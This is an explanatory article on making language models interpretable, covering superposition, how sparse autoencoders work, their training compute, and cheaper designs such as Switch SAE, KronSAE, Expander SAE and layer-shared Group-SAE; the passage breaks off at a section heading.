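# Cheaper sparse autoencoders and language models built to be interpretable

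## Why language models are hard to read, and the costs of making them readable

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Engineers choose its overall design, but training sets its billions of weights, and nobody decides what any particular weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to work this out after training. Researchers try to trace a model's output back to the computations that produced it, roughly as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. They hope to explain bad behaviour they have already seen, and perhaps to detect bad behaviour they haven't seen yet.

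Researchers who want a readable language model can leave the model alone and train a second network to explain it, most often a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but this takes a lot of compute. Or they can make the model interpretable by design, constraining its architecture or training so that people can read its parts directly, and accept any resulting loss in performance. Both approaches assume that the parts of an ordinary model mean little on their own. Some researchers now dispute that assumption, but it shaped the field, and it comes from how these models are built.

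### What a transformer computes

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in some large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

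Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. Attention moves information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a weight for each earlier token, takes the weighted average of those tokens' streams, and adds a transformed version to the current token's stream. At the word "she", for instance, a head might bring over information about a person named two sentences earlier.

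The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately, and its units are called neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Many recent models multiply the result by another weighted sum, so a neuron's value can also be negative. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by its value and adds the result to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). So each neuron responds to a particular pattern in the stream and writes along a fixed direction.

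An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer, whether in the residual stream or in one of the layer's parts. The individual numbers in the residual stream have no special meaning, because an engineer could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave identically. Rotating the neurons would change the result, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron individually. If a transformer has ready-made units that a person could read one at a time, the neurons are the obvious candidates.

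### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer can't tell which of these the neuron is responding to from its activity alone.

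The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in Korean", and researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Because these directions overlap, they interfere: when one feature is active, others appear to be slightly active too.

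Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this can happen. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, it fitted in more of them at angles that made them interfere with each other. A purely linear network never did this, because it lacked the ReLU at the output, which can filter out weak interference.

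Suppose a network represents five features as directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. A feature active at strength 1 then produces a reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and a negative reading on the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying the ReLU removes the false readings. This fails when the two features on either side of a third are active together, because each pushes the other's reading below 0.31. Both outputs are then zero, and the inactive feature between them appears active instead. If each feature is active on one token in 20, independently, a given pair is active together on only one token in 400. The network may therefore do better to accept the occasional mistake than to leave three features out.

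It is harder to say whether large models do the same, and Elhage and Hume's group thought it very unclear how far the toy results generalise. A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, since a network could keep its features at right angles to each other without aligning them with its neurons. But space in the residual stream is limited. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain a hundred times as many neurons as there are dimensions to carry their output.

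### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the features outnumber the neurons, one remedy is to look for the directions themselves. An SAE is a small network that rebuilds an activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Researchers run the language model over a large body of text, collect its activations at one location, and train the SAE to reproduce them. For an activation x with n entries, the calculation is:

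- encoder: z = σ(Ex + b)
- decoder: x̂ = Dz + c
- training loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The vector z holds one value for each latent, or dictionary entry. The number of latents, F, is the dictionary size, and it is usually many times n. The matrix E computes how strongly each latent responds, b and c are learned offsets, and each column of D is the direction that one latent stands for. The function σ sets most latents to zero. The loss adds the squared reconstruction error to a penalty S for using too many latents, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Training does not specify what each latent should represent. People (or other models) interpret the latents afterwards from the texts that activate them, and a given latent might not match a real feature of the model.

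In a small example, the activation is x = (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) and the dictionary has five latents. The offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so each latent's raw response is the dot product of its direction with x.

| Latent | Direction | Raw response | Two largest kept | Best values under an L1 penalty, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
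| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuilt vector | | | (2.0, 0.6, 0.8) | (1.5, 0.3, 0.4) |
| Squared error | | | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Keeping the two largest responses gives 2.0 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.0 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.0, 0.6, 0.8). Subtracting this from x leaves (0, 0.4, −0.3), so the squared error is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, or about 5 percent of the squared length of x. The number of active latents, written L0, is two.

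The last column shows the problem with the older sparsity rule. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a ReLU with an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values. L1 changes smoothly, so gradient-based training can reduce it, whereas L0 is a count that changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient. But L1 depends on the size of the latents as well as their number, so minimizing it also shrinks the latents the SAE keeps. In the example, the same two latents remain active, but the error triples. An SAE could also lower the L1 penalty without becoming sparser by halving every latent and doubling every column of D, so researchers fix the length of each column at one.

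Later rules separate the choice of latents from their values. TopK keeps the k largest responses and needs no sparsity penalty, so L0 is exactly k for every token, including tokens that carry very little information. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied TopK to OpenAI's GPT-4.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this by pooling the responses from a whole batch of tokens and keeping the largest, so k is only the average number kept per token. Suppose a second token in the example has the activation (−0.6, −0.8, 0), which is exactly latent 5. Its positive responses are 1.0 for latent 5 and a spurious 0.36 for latent 4. TopK with k = 2 would keep both and spoil a perfect reconstruction. BatchTopK would keep three latents for the first token and one for the second, and rebuild both exactly with the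 same total of four. After training there may be no batch to pool, so Bussmann and his co-authors switch to a fixed threshold, which is the smallest value kept in each batch, averaged over a number of batches.

JumpReLU has a separate learned threshold for each latent. It sets responses below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. In the example, a threshold of 0.7 would reproduce the "two largest" column. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train it with a penalty on L0 itself. For any single token, a tiny change in the threshold usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. But the average loss over many tokens changes smoothly, and they estimate its slope from the responses in a narrow window around the threshold. Training raises a threshold as long as the latents this would switch off each reduce the reconstruction error by less than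 the penalty λ they add.

None of the newer rules is clearly best. Rajamanoharan's team found JumpReLU at least as accurate as TopK on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Bussmann's team found BatchTopK better than both on the small model GPT-2. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity level they tried, but it did less harm to the model's predictions only at the sparsest level. BatchTopK also has a practical advantage, since users can set the average L0 directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it, as they must with JumpReLU.

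Larger dictionaries also bring the problem of dead latents, which have stopped activating. A latent is usually considered dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, Gao and his OpenAI co-authors saw up to 90 percent of latents die, and they note that a 34-million-latent SAE from Anthropic had only 12 million live ones. They reduced the share of dead latents to 7 percent in their own 16-million-latent SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the error left by the live ones.

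Explained variance, a common measure of reconstruction quality, is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE captures. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. But a high score does not guarantee that the SAE explains anything. Gao's group point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could reconstruct activations perfectly with an L0 of one, without explaining them, by giving every possible activation its own latent.

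### Compute, substitution loss and capability cost

The most visible burden is the compute needed to train the explainer, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). In a standard SAE both matrices have n × F entries, so the work per token grows in proportion to the dictionary's size. OpenAI trained a 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens for just one layer of one model. Covering more of a model requires many SAEs. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained them at three places in every layer of two small Qwen3 models, but covered only some layers of a larger one.

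Substitution loss measures what the explanation leaves out. Researchers run the language model, replace its real activation x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂ partway through, and record how much the prediction error rises. This is a more telling test than squared error, because a small error in the wrong direction can ruin a prediction, while a large one elsewhere may not matter. One common measure compares the damage with that of setting the activation to zero. OpenAI's big SAE recovered 98.2 percent of GPT-4's performance by this measure, but zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that almost any replacement scores well by comparison. Gao and his co-authors preferred to estimate how much training compute would produce a language model as good as GPT-4 with the SAE's substitution, which was 10 percent of the compute used to train GPT-4.

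Capability cost is the performance that a model designed to be interpretable loses, at equal training compute, because of that constraint. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of these designs, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe the historical trade-off as severe, since models that were transparent by construction couldn't handle complex language tasks. They think recent designs have become competitive. A capability cost affects everyone who uses the model, including people who never look inside it, whereas a poor SAE only makes the explanation worse and doesn't affect people who use the original model.

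### Three views of the problem

Researchers disagree about which of these drawbacks to accept. Some would keep the ordinary model and work on SAEs that are more accurate and need less compute. Others would build readable structure into the model from the start, because an SAE only approximates the computation it explains and may miss important parts of it. A third view, which has gained ground most recently, is that ordinary neurons are already readable enough. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) in one open model have one main function, and argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition.

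The preferred way to make language models readable has changed more than once. In 2022 Anthropic researchers tried changing the architecture, with a softmax linear unit that discouraged neurons from mixing features. SAEs became the main approach after October 2023, when Bricken, Templeton and their co-authors used one to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. By the middle of 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. In 2025 researchers returned to changing the architecture, notably with transformers in which almost all the weights are zero. In January 2026 Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAEs do, and by November both Goodfire and Anthropic had published experiments that supported reading neurons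 directly. SAE research has continued throughout, and the Qwen3 collection dates from June 2026.

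## Explaining ordinary models after training: the case, the compute bill and cheaper encoders

Explaining a model after training leaves its weights unchanged, so the model stays as capable as it was. Its developers can use whatever architecture and training recipe performs best, and don't have to be persuaded to release a weaker model that is easier to interpret. If an SAE turns out badly, researchers can train another, whereas a team that built the wrong structure into a model would have to repeat the pretraining. Researchers also don't need to have trained the model themselves, and most of the experiments below use other organisations' open models.

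An SAE can help change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a Qwen3 model that switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team ranked the SAE's latents by how strongly they responded to the faulty answer and found a very active one for Chinese text. Suppressing its direction in the residual stream during generation removed the stray Chinese. Such edits can also change behaviour they weren't meant to change. When He and colleagues amplified a refusal latent in Qwen3-4B, the model's refusal rate rose from 68.5 to 95 percent on unsafe prompts from one test set, but also from about 3 to 52 percent on safe prompts. Users who dislike the result can restore the original model by switching the edit off.

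All of this depends on having enough compute for the SAE. Larger models need larger dictionaries, which take more compute, and one part of the SAE uses most of it.

### Where the compute for one SAE goes

Let d be the width of an activation (its number of entries) and F the dictionary size (the number of latents). *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives a width of 2,304 for residual-stream activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. An SAE with 65,536 latents for this model has an encoder matrix of 2,304 × 65,536 weights, so applying the matrix to one token takes dF, or about 151 million, multiplications.

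The decoder matrix is as big as the encoder matrix, but inactive latents contribute nothing to the reconstruction. With k = 32 active latents, the decoder needs only 32 of its columns, which takes kd, or about 74,000, multiplications. That is about 2,000 times fewer than the encoder needs, because the encoder must compute all 65,536 responses to find the 32 largest.

Training adds more computation, with six main parts to each step: the forward passes of the encoder and the decoder, and the gradients for the encoder, the decoder, the latents and the offset that the SAE subtracts from its input. In a naive implementation, each part takes about dF multiplications per token, or 906 million in all for the Gemma example. Training the 2-billion-parameter model takes roughly 6 billion per token, so training one modest SAE on one layer takes about 15 percent as much compute per token as training the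 entire model. Training the SAE is practical mainly because it uses less than a billion tokens in most of the experiments below, compared with trillions for a modern language model.

### What OpenAI found when it scaled up

Much of what people know about these costs dates from 2024, when Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4, the largest with 16 million latents. They wrote kernels (low-level GPU routines) that exploit the sparsity of the latents. Inactive latents don't affect the output, so the decoder's forward pass and the gradients for the encoder, decoder and latents need only the active ones. To compute the offset's gradient, they summed gradients over the whole batch before multiplying by the encoder matrix, which replaces one large multiplication per token with one per batch. Only the encoder's forward pass remains dense, so in theory the kernels cut compute up to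 sixfold.

After that, the encoder's forward pass took much of the remaining compute, and its raw responses took much of the memory. Gao's group at OpenAI used batches of 131,072 tokens in most of its experiments. At that size, the encoder of an SAE with 16 million latents produces about 2 trillion raw responses per batch. The group split this SAE into 512 pieces to fit it across its GPUs, and says a naive implementation could be ten times slower at the largest scales.

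Dead latents also waste compute, since the encoder calculates their responses for every token whether or not they ever activate. To revive them, OpenAI used an extra loss term that reuses these responses and added only about 10 percent to the compute.

The same experiments produced scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs that relate the error to the resources spent. The conference version of the paper by Gao and colleagues gives this one for GPT-4:

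- L = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

Here L is the squared error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation, and C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The fit covers budgets from roughly a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Returns diminish quickly. At C = 10⁻⁷ the formula gives an error of 0.31, and a hundred times more compute lowers it only to 0.24. The 0.09 term remains however much compute is used, perhaps because some of the activation is unstructured noise. Halving the rest of the error would take nearly 4,000 times as much compute.

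Gao's group warn against reading too much into this formula, because reconstruction is easier with a bigger dictionary and researchers want the latents more than the reconstruction. They therefore also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew as about F^0.65. Since the compute per token grows in proportion to F, the total grows as about F^1.65. Doubling the dictionary therefore roughly triples the compute, and a dictionary ten times larger needs about 45 times as much. OpenAI ran short of compute before its 16-million-latent SAE had converged.

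Larger SAEs seemed worth training because, on GPT-2, their latents generally matched known concepts better and had simpler explanations. But among models of the GPT-4 family, larger models needed SAEs with more latents to reach the same error. As models grow, researchers must therefore train larger SAEs or accept higher error, so the case for explaining models after training is strongest for a model of fixed size.

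### What the public collections cover

Few researchers can run jobs of this size, so several companies have released collections of trained SAEs. Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large set for its Gemma 2 models. In a 2025 technical report, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues described its successor, Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 family.

*Qwen-Scope* covers the residual stream at every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. Each layer has two SAEs, one with 50 active latents per token and the other with 100, for a total of 544. Their dictionaries range from about 32,000 to 128,000 latents. The Qwen Team trained the SAEs on its own pretraining data, and almost all of them have a negligible number of dead latents.

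Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers and a residual stream 5,120 entries wide, and its SAEs in that release have about 80,000 latents each. Encoding one token takes around 420 million multiplications at each layer, or 27 billion over all the layers. The model itself needs about 27 billion to process the token, so encoding it at every layer roughly doubles the computation. The 128 SAEs for this model contain about 107 billion weights in total, four times as many as the model itself.

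The Qwen3-Instruct collection from He and colleagues is smaller but covers more places inside the models. The Qwen Team trained most of its SAEs on base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, while He's group used the instruction-tuned versions that people talk to. They trained on public educational text with 14 Nvidia H20-3e GPUs, and have so far covered only the first nine layers of Qwen3-8B, the largest of their three models. They describe training such collections as highly resource-intensive, and the extra compute for a larger dictionary didn't always help. At the attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B, a dictionary of 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than one of 16,000.

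### Switch SAE: choosing one small dictionary per token

OpenAI's researchers suggested borrowing an idea from language models called a mixture of experts, in which each input passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to SAEs. They divide the SAE into N smaller ones, the experts, and each activation goes to just one of them:

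1. A router, which is a small matrix with one row per expert, gives each expert a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
2. The expert with the highest probability encodes the activation, keeps its k largest latents and decodes them. The other experts do nothing.
3. The SAE multiplies the expert's output by the router's probability. This lets gradients reach the router, which would otherwise learn nothing from a hard choice.
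4. A second loss term penalizes uneven use, so that a few experts don't end up with most of the tokens.

Mudide's group trained these SAEs on about 820 million tokens of activations from GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 entries. Their ordinary TopK baseline had 24,576 latents, so its encoder needed about 19 million multiplications per token. Sixteen experts with 1,536 latents each have the same total number of latents, but running the chosen expert takes only 1.2 million multiplications, plus about 12,000 for the router.

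At equal dictionary size, the Switch SAEs were somewhat less accurate than TopK SAEs, although they mostly beat the older ReLU design with an L1 penalty. At equal compute, they did better than TopK. A Switch SAE with eight experts of 24,576 latents each used about as much compute per token as the single baseline SAE. With eight times as many latents, it had a lower error and degraded GPT-2's predictions less. Switch SAEs could often match a TopK SAE's error with about a tenth of the training compute.

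The loss of accuracy at equal size probably comes from duplication. If a feature appears in many contexts, tokens that contain it will go to different experts, and each of those experts has to learn it separately. In the Switch SAEs, between 5 and 10 percent of latents had a near-copy, which Mudide's group defined as another latent whose direction has a cosine similarity above 0.9. The ordinary TopK SAE had almost none. Duplicates are also a nuisance for users of the dictionary, since an edit to one copy might leave the others untouched, though Mudide's group didn't test this.

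Duplication also means that a Switch SAE doesn't save memory for weights, because training has to store every expert's weights and a Switch SAE needs more latents than a TopK SAE to reach the same error. This gap narrowed as the SAEs grew. A Switch SAE does use less memory for raw responses, since only one expert computes them. On a large cluster, each expert could have its own GPU, which would make the extra weights easier to store.

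The results depend on where in the model the SAE is applied. On the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, with eight experts and 65,536 latents, explained variance fell only slightly, from 0.961 to 0.955. On the MLP output at layer 8 of GPT-2, it fell from 0.782 to 0.733, and the share of the model's performance that the SAE preserved (measured against setting the activation to zero) fell from 0.868 to 0.801. The drops were similar on attention outputs. Someone who wants to cover all three sites, as He's group did, would have less reason to use this design.

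### KronSAE: building latents from shared parts

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) keeps a single dictionary but does not give every latent its own row of encoder weights. Instead, each latent combines two units called pre-latents, which it shares with other latents, so the encoder needs less compute.

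The encoder has h heads. Each head contains m "base" pre-latents and n "extension" pre-latents, and each of these computes an ordinary weighted sum of the activation. (The letter n here counts pre-latents, not the entries of the activation.) The head then pairs every base with every extension, which gives mn post-latents, and these are the entries of the dictionary. If a base has the response u and an extension has the response v, their post-latent has the value:

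- √(uv) if u and v are both positive
- 0 otherwise

Kurochkin's group call this rule mAND because, like a logical AND, it gives a nonzero value only when both parents are active. The square root keeps the values on about the same scale as the inputs. Suppose a head has base responses of 4 and −1 and extension responses of 1 and 9. The first base gives post-latents of √4 = 2 and √36 = 6, and the second gives two zeros because it is negative. TopK then selects the k largest post-latents across all the heads, and an ordinary decoder, with a separate direction for each post-latent, rebuilds the activation.

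For Gemma 2 2B with h = 4,096 heads and m = n = 4, each head has 4 + 4 = 8 pre-latents and produces 4 × 4 = 16 post-latents. The dictionary therefore has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 entries, as before, but the encoder matrix needs rows only for the 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 pre-latents. Encoding a token takes about 75 million multiplications (2,304 × 32,768), compared with 151 million for the ordinary encoder. The mAND step adds 65,536 products and square roots, which is negligible by comparison.

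In general, the encoder's compute changes by a factor of (m + n)/(mn). With m = n = 8, it would fall to a quarter. With m = 1, it rises slightly, since each head then has one more pre-latent than post-latents. In the layer-by-layer comparisons, the settings with m = 1 matched TopK's accuracy, while the settings that save compute were usually slightly less accurate.

Kurochkin's group trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B with 250 million tokens each, at an early, a middle and a late layer, and with dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents. They could cut the encoder's FLOPs by over 40 percent while explained variance dropped by less than 1 percent. The choice of activation rule made more difference. In one comparison with 64 active latents, explained variance was 0.853 for KronSAE and 0.852 for the standard encoder when both used TopK, but 0.828 for KronSAE and 0.844 for the standard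 encoder when both used JumpReLU. He's group chose JumpReLU for their Qwen3 collection, so they couldn't switch to KronSAE without losing some explained variance.

Kurochkin and his co-authors treat the saving as a side benefit. They mainly argue that features come in related groups and that an encoder with shared parts suits them better. One base pre-latent in their Gemma SAE responded to the suffix "-like", to compass directions and regions, and to spiritual ideas. Pairing it with an extension for regional descriptions gave a post-latent for geographical directions, and pairing it with an extension for spiritual concepts gave a post-latent for spirituality and consciousness. But a third pairing gave a post-latent for steroids and hormones, which no one would expect from either parent's description. The AND reading is a useful guide to these latents but doesn't explain all of them.

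With m of at least 2, KronSAE's post-latents matched or beat those of the corresponding standard SAEs in automated interpretability tests, where one language model describes a latent and another predicts from the description when it will be active. The design also reduced absorption, a fault in which a broad latent does not activate on cases that a narrower one already covers. For example, a latent for words that start with L might not activate on "Lion" because another latent already represents lions. The pre-latents were harder to interpret, as one would expect when half as many units carry the same information.

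### Expander SAE: removing most of the weights

A third design shrinks the dictionary by deleting weights. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) proposes a version in which each latent can use only s of the activation's d entries. A random mask picks those entries before training and never changes, and the encoder uses the same weights as the decoder. With F latents, the decoder has sF learned weights instead of dF.

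The name comes from expander graphs, sparse networks in which any small group of points on one side connects to many different points on the other. If small groups of latents connect to many different entries, the latents that produced a given activation are easier to identify. Mendoza-Smith proves that, under certain conditions, each noise-free activation has only one sparse explanation in such a dictionary. The trained SAEs did not meet those conditions, so the proof motivates the approach but does not apply to them.

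A dense SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on Qwen2.5-3B's 2,048-entry residual stream, has 33.6 million learned decoder weights. Allowing only seven entries per latent reduces that to 114,688, a factor of 293. Mendoza-Smith reports that the smaller SAE keeps 84 percent of the dense SAE's score for preserving the model's performance at layer 12 (0.828 against 0.983).

The score of 0.828 makes the compressed SAE look better than it is, because the baseline is again a zeroed activation. Zeroing raised the model's prediction loss from 2.29 to 15.98, so a score of 0.828 corresponds to a loss of about 4.6, while the dense SAE's score corresponds to about 2.5. The compressed SAE therefore increases the intact model's loss by about ten times as much as the dense SAE does.

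Part of the problem may be that the residual stream's individual entries have no special meaning, so there is no reason to expect a real feature to use only seven of them. The encoder also causes part of the problem. Mendoza-Smith replaced the trained encoder with a slower search that picks latents one at a time and readjusts all their values after each pick. With the same seven-entry dictionary, the score rose from 0.828 to 0.901. But on the small model Pythia-70M, the search processed only about 13,000 tokens per second, while the trained encoder processed 1.8 million.

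The randomness of the mask seems to help. On Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has 512 entries, Mendoza-Smith compared it with a mask that assigned latents to a few fixed blocks of entries. With 200 entries per latent, 0.7 percent of latents were dead with the random mask and 6.2 percent with the block mask. Pruning a trained dense SAE to its 200 largest weights per latent worked even better, but that requires training the SAE twice.

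Heavy compression also made the latents less readable. Two language models rated the coherence of a sample of latents from 1 to 5 without being told which SAE each came from. Latents with seven entries averaged 2.83, compared with 3.59 for the dense SAE. Those with 200 entries averaged 3.72, about the same as the dense SAE, with 2.6 times fewer decoder weights. These results come from a very small model and only 200,000 training tokens.

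The seven-entry encoder was slower than the dense one on the same GPU, processing 1.8 million tokens per second compared with 2.2 million. GPUs are built for large, regular matrix multiplications, and gathering scattered entries can take longer than multiplying everything. The Expander SAE's advantage is that it needs less storage, which could matter for collections like Alibaba's, where the dictionaries are larger than the models.

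### How much of the training run these designs save

The table gives counts for the three designs, each for an SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The counts follow from the formulas above and leave out biases. Mendoza-Smith tested the Expander SAE on other models, with up to 102 entries per latent on the larger ones.

| Design | Encoder multiplications per token | Learned weights | Main drawback |
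|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 151 million | 302 million | Cost of the dense encoder |
| Switch SAE, 8 experts | 19 million | 302 million | Duplicated latents; weaker on MLP and attention outputs |
| KronSAE, h = 4,096, m = n = 4 | 75 million | 226 million | Slightly lower explained variance |
| Expander SAE, 102 entries per latent | 7 million in theory | 7 million | Much higher substitution loss; no faster in practice |

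Without sparse kernels, KronSAE saves about a quarter of the compute needed to train an SAE. It halves the three computations in each training step that involve the encoder matrix and leaves the other three, which involve the decoder matrix, unchanged. With OpenAI's sparse kernels, everything except the encoder's forward pass needs little compute, so adding KronSAE would save close to half of the remaining compute.

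Even then, the language model has to produce the activations. Running Gemma 2 2B up to its middle layer takes about a billion multiplications per token, roughly one for each weight used. With sparse kernels, an ordinary SAE adds 151 million and KronSAE adds 75 million, so KronSAE reduces the total by about 7 percent. An encoder that required no computation would reduce it by only 13 percent. Researchers can run the language model less often by storing the activations and training several SAEs on them, but the activations for a billion tokens at this layer would fill about 4.6 terabytes at two bytes per number.

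Reducing encoder compute matters more for large dictionaries. With a million latents, an ordinary encoder would need 2.4 billion multiplications per token, more than twice what it takes to produce the activation, and KronSAE with the same m and n would save about 35 percent of the run's compute. The encoder also accounts for a larger share of the compute when a single pass through the model supplies activations for SAEs at every layer.

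## Training fewer autoencoders, reusing them and using lower precision

A cheaper encoder lowers the cost of each SAE, but researchers who want to cover an entire model usually train one for every layer. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, write the total compute as:

- A + LT

Here A is the compute needed to produce the activations, T is the compute needed to train one SAE on them, and L is the number of layers. Designs such as KronSAE and Switch SAE reduce T. Researchers can also train fewer than L SAEs, start from already trained weights, use less data, or store numbers with fewer bits.

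The formula counts A only once because a single pass through the model produces activations at every layer. Using the activations from every layer requires a lot of storage or memory. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, saved the activations of one layer before training, which was manageable because they used only 5 to 50 million of them. For a billion tokens, the activations from all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would fill about 120 terabytes at two bytes per number. Researchers could instead train all the SAEs while the model runs, but then all the SAEs would have to fit in GPU memory at once.

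Running the model again for each layer avoids both problems but takes more compute. The totals that Ghilardi's group report for Pythia 1B, a small open model with 16 layers, imply that producing the activations once (A) takes about 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and training one SAE (T) takes about 0.67 × 10¹⁸. Producing the activations once and training all 16 SAEs takes 12.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Repeating the full pass for every layer would raise the total to about 39 × 10¹⁸, or about 25 × 10¹⁸ if each pass stopped at the layer whose activations were needed.

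### Sharing an SAE between neighbouring layers

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream is often similar from one layer to the next. Ghilardi and his co-authors use this to train one SAE for several layers:

1. They run 10 million tokens through the model and measure the average angle between a token's activations at each pair of layers, as a fraction of 180 degrees.
2. They start with every layer in its own group and repeatedly merge the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the largest distance between a layer in one and a layer in the other.
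3. For each possible number of groups G, they take the largest distance inside each group and average these values. They call the result the average maximum angular distance, or AMAD.
4. They choose the smallest G for which AMAD is below 0.2, or 36 degrees.
5. They train one SAE per group. For each token, it receives the activation from a randomly chosen layer in its group.

They compare angles because an SAE's directions all have the same length, so two activations that point the same way tend to activate the same latents. They set the threshold at 0.2 because reconstruction worsened faster above it in their experiments. Since AMAD is an average, a grouping can pass even if one of its groups exceeds the threshold. For example, three groups with maximum distances of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 have an AMAD of 0.17.

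With G groups, the total compute falls from A + LT to A + GT, so the share saved is (L − G)T / (A + LT). For a model with 24 layers and 12 groups, if T equals A, the total falls from 25A to 13A, a saving of 48 percent. If T is a quarter of A, the total falls from 7A to 4A, a saving of 43 percent.

The saving shrinks further when training the SAEs takes less compute. A full pass through Gemma 2 2B takes about 2 billion multiplications per token. For the SAEs with 65,536 latents described earlier, training 13 instead of 26 would save 46 percent of the total compute with a naive implementation, but only 33 percent with OpenAI's sparse kernels.

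Ghilardi and colleagues tested the method on three Pythia models, training each SAE on a billion tokens. They also tried groups of nearly equal size and a separate, smaller SAE for every layer, both using the same compute as the method. The last three columns give the average percentage increase in the model's prediction loss when a reconstruction replaced the activation at one layer.

| Model | Layers | Groups | Compute saved | Groups chosen by angle | Evenly spaced groups | Smaller SAEs |
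|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 6 | 42.5% | 6.0% | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 9 | 53.3% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 6 | 53.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% | 8.1% |

Full-sized SAEs for every layer would have done only about 0.6 percentage points better than the groups. On Pythia 1B, shrinking each SAE from 32,768 latents to 12,288 did more harm than sharing SAEs did. Evenly spaced groups provided most of the benefit to the model's predictions that clustered groups did, and on the smallest model they did better. Clustering did improve reconstruction, where evenly spaced groups were about as inaccurate as the smaller SAEs.

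Grouping also leaves fewer dictionaries for people or models to label, and labelling a large collection can cost thousands of dollars. In automated tests, the shared latents were about as interpretable as those from single layers. But the three models all came from one family, and the largest had only a billion parameters. A single SAE for all the layers gave the worst results, so the method depends on neighbouring layers being similar.

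### Starting from an existing SAE

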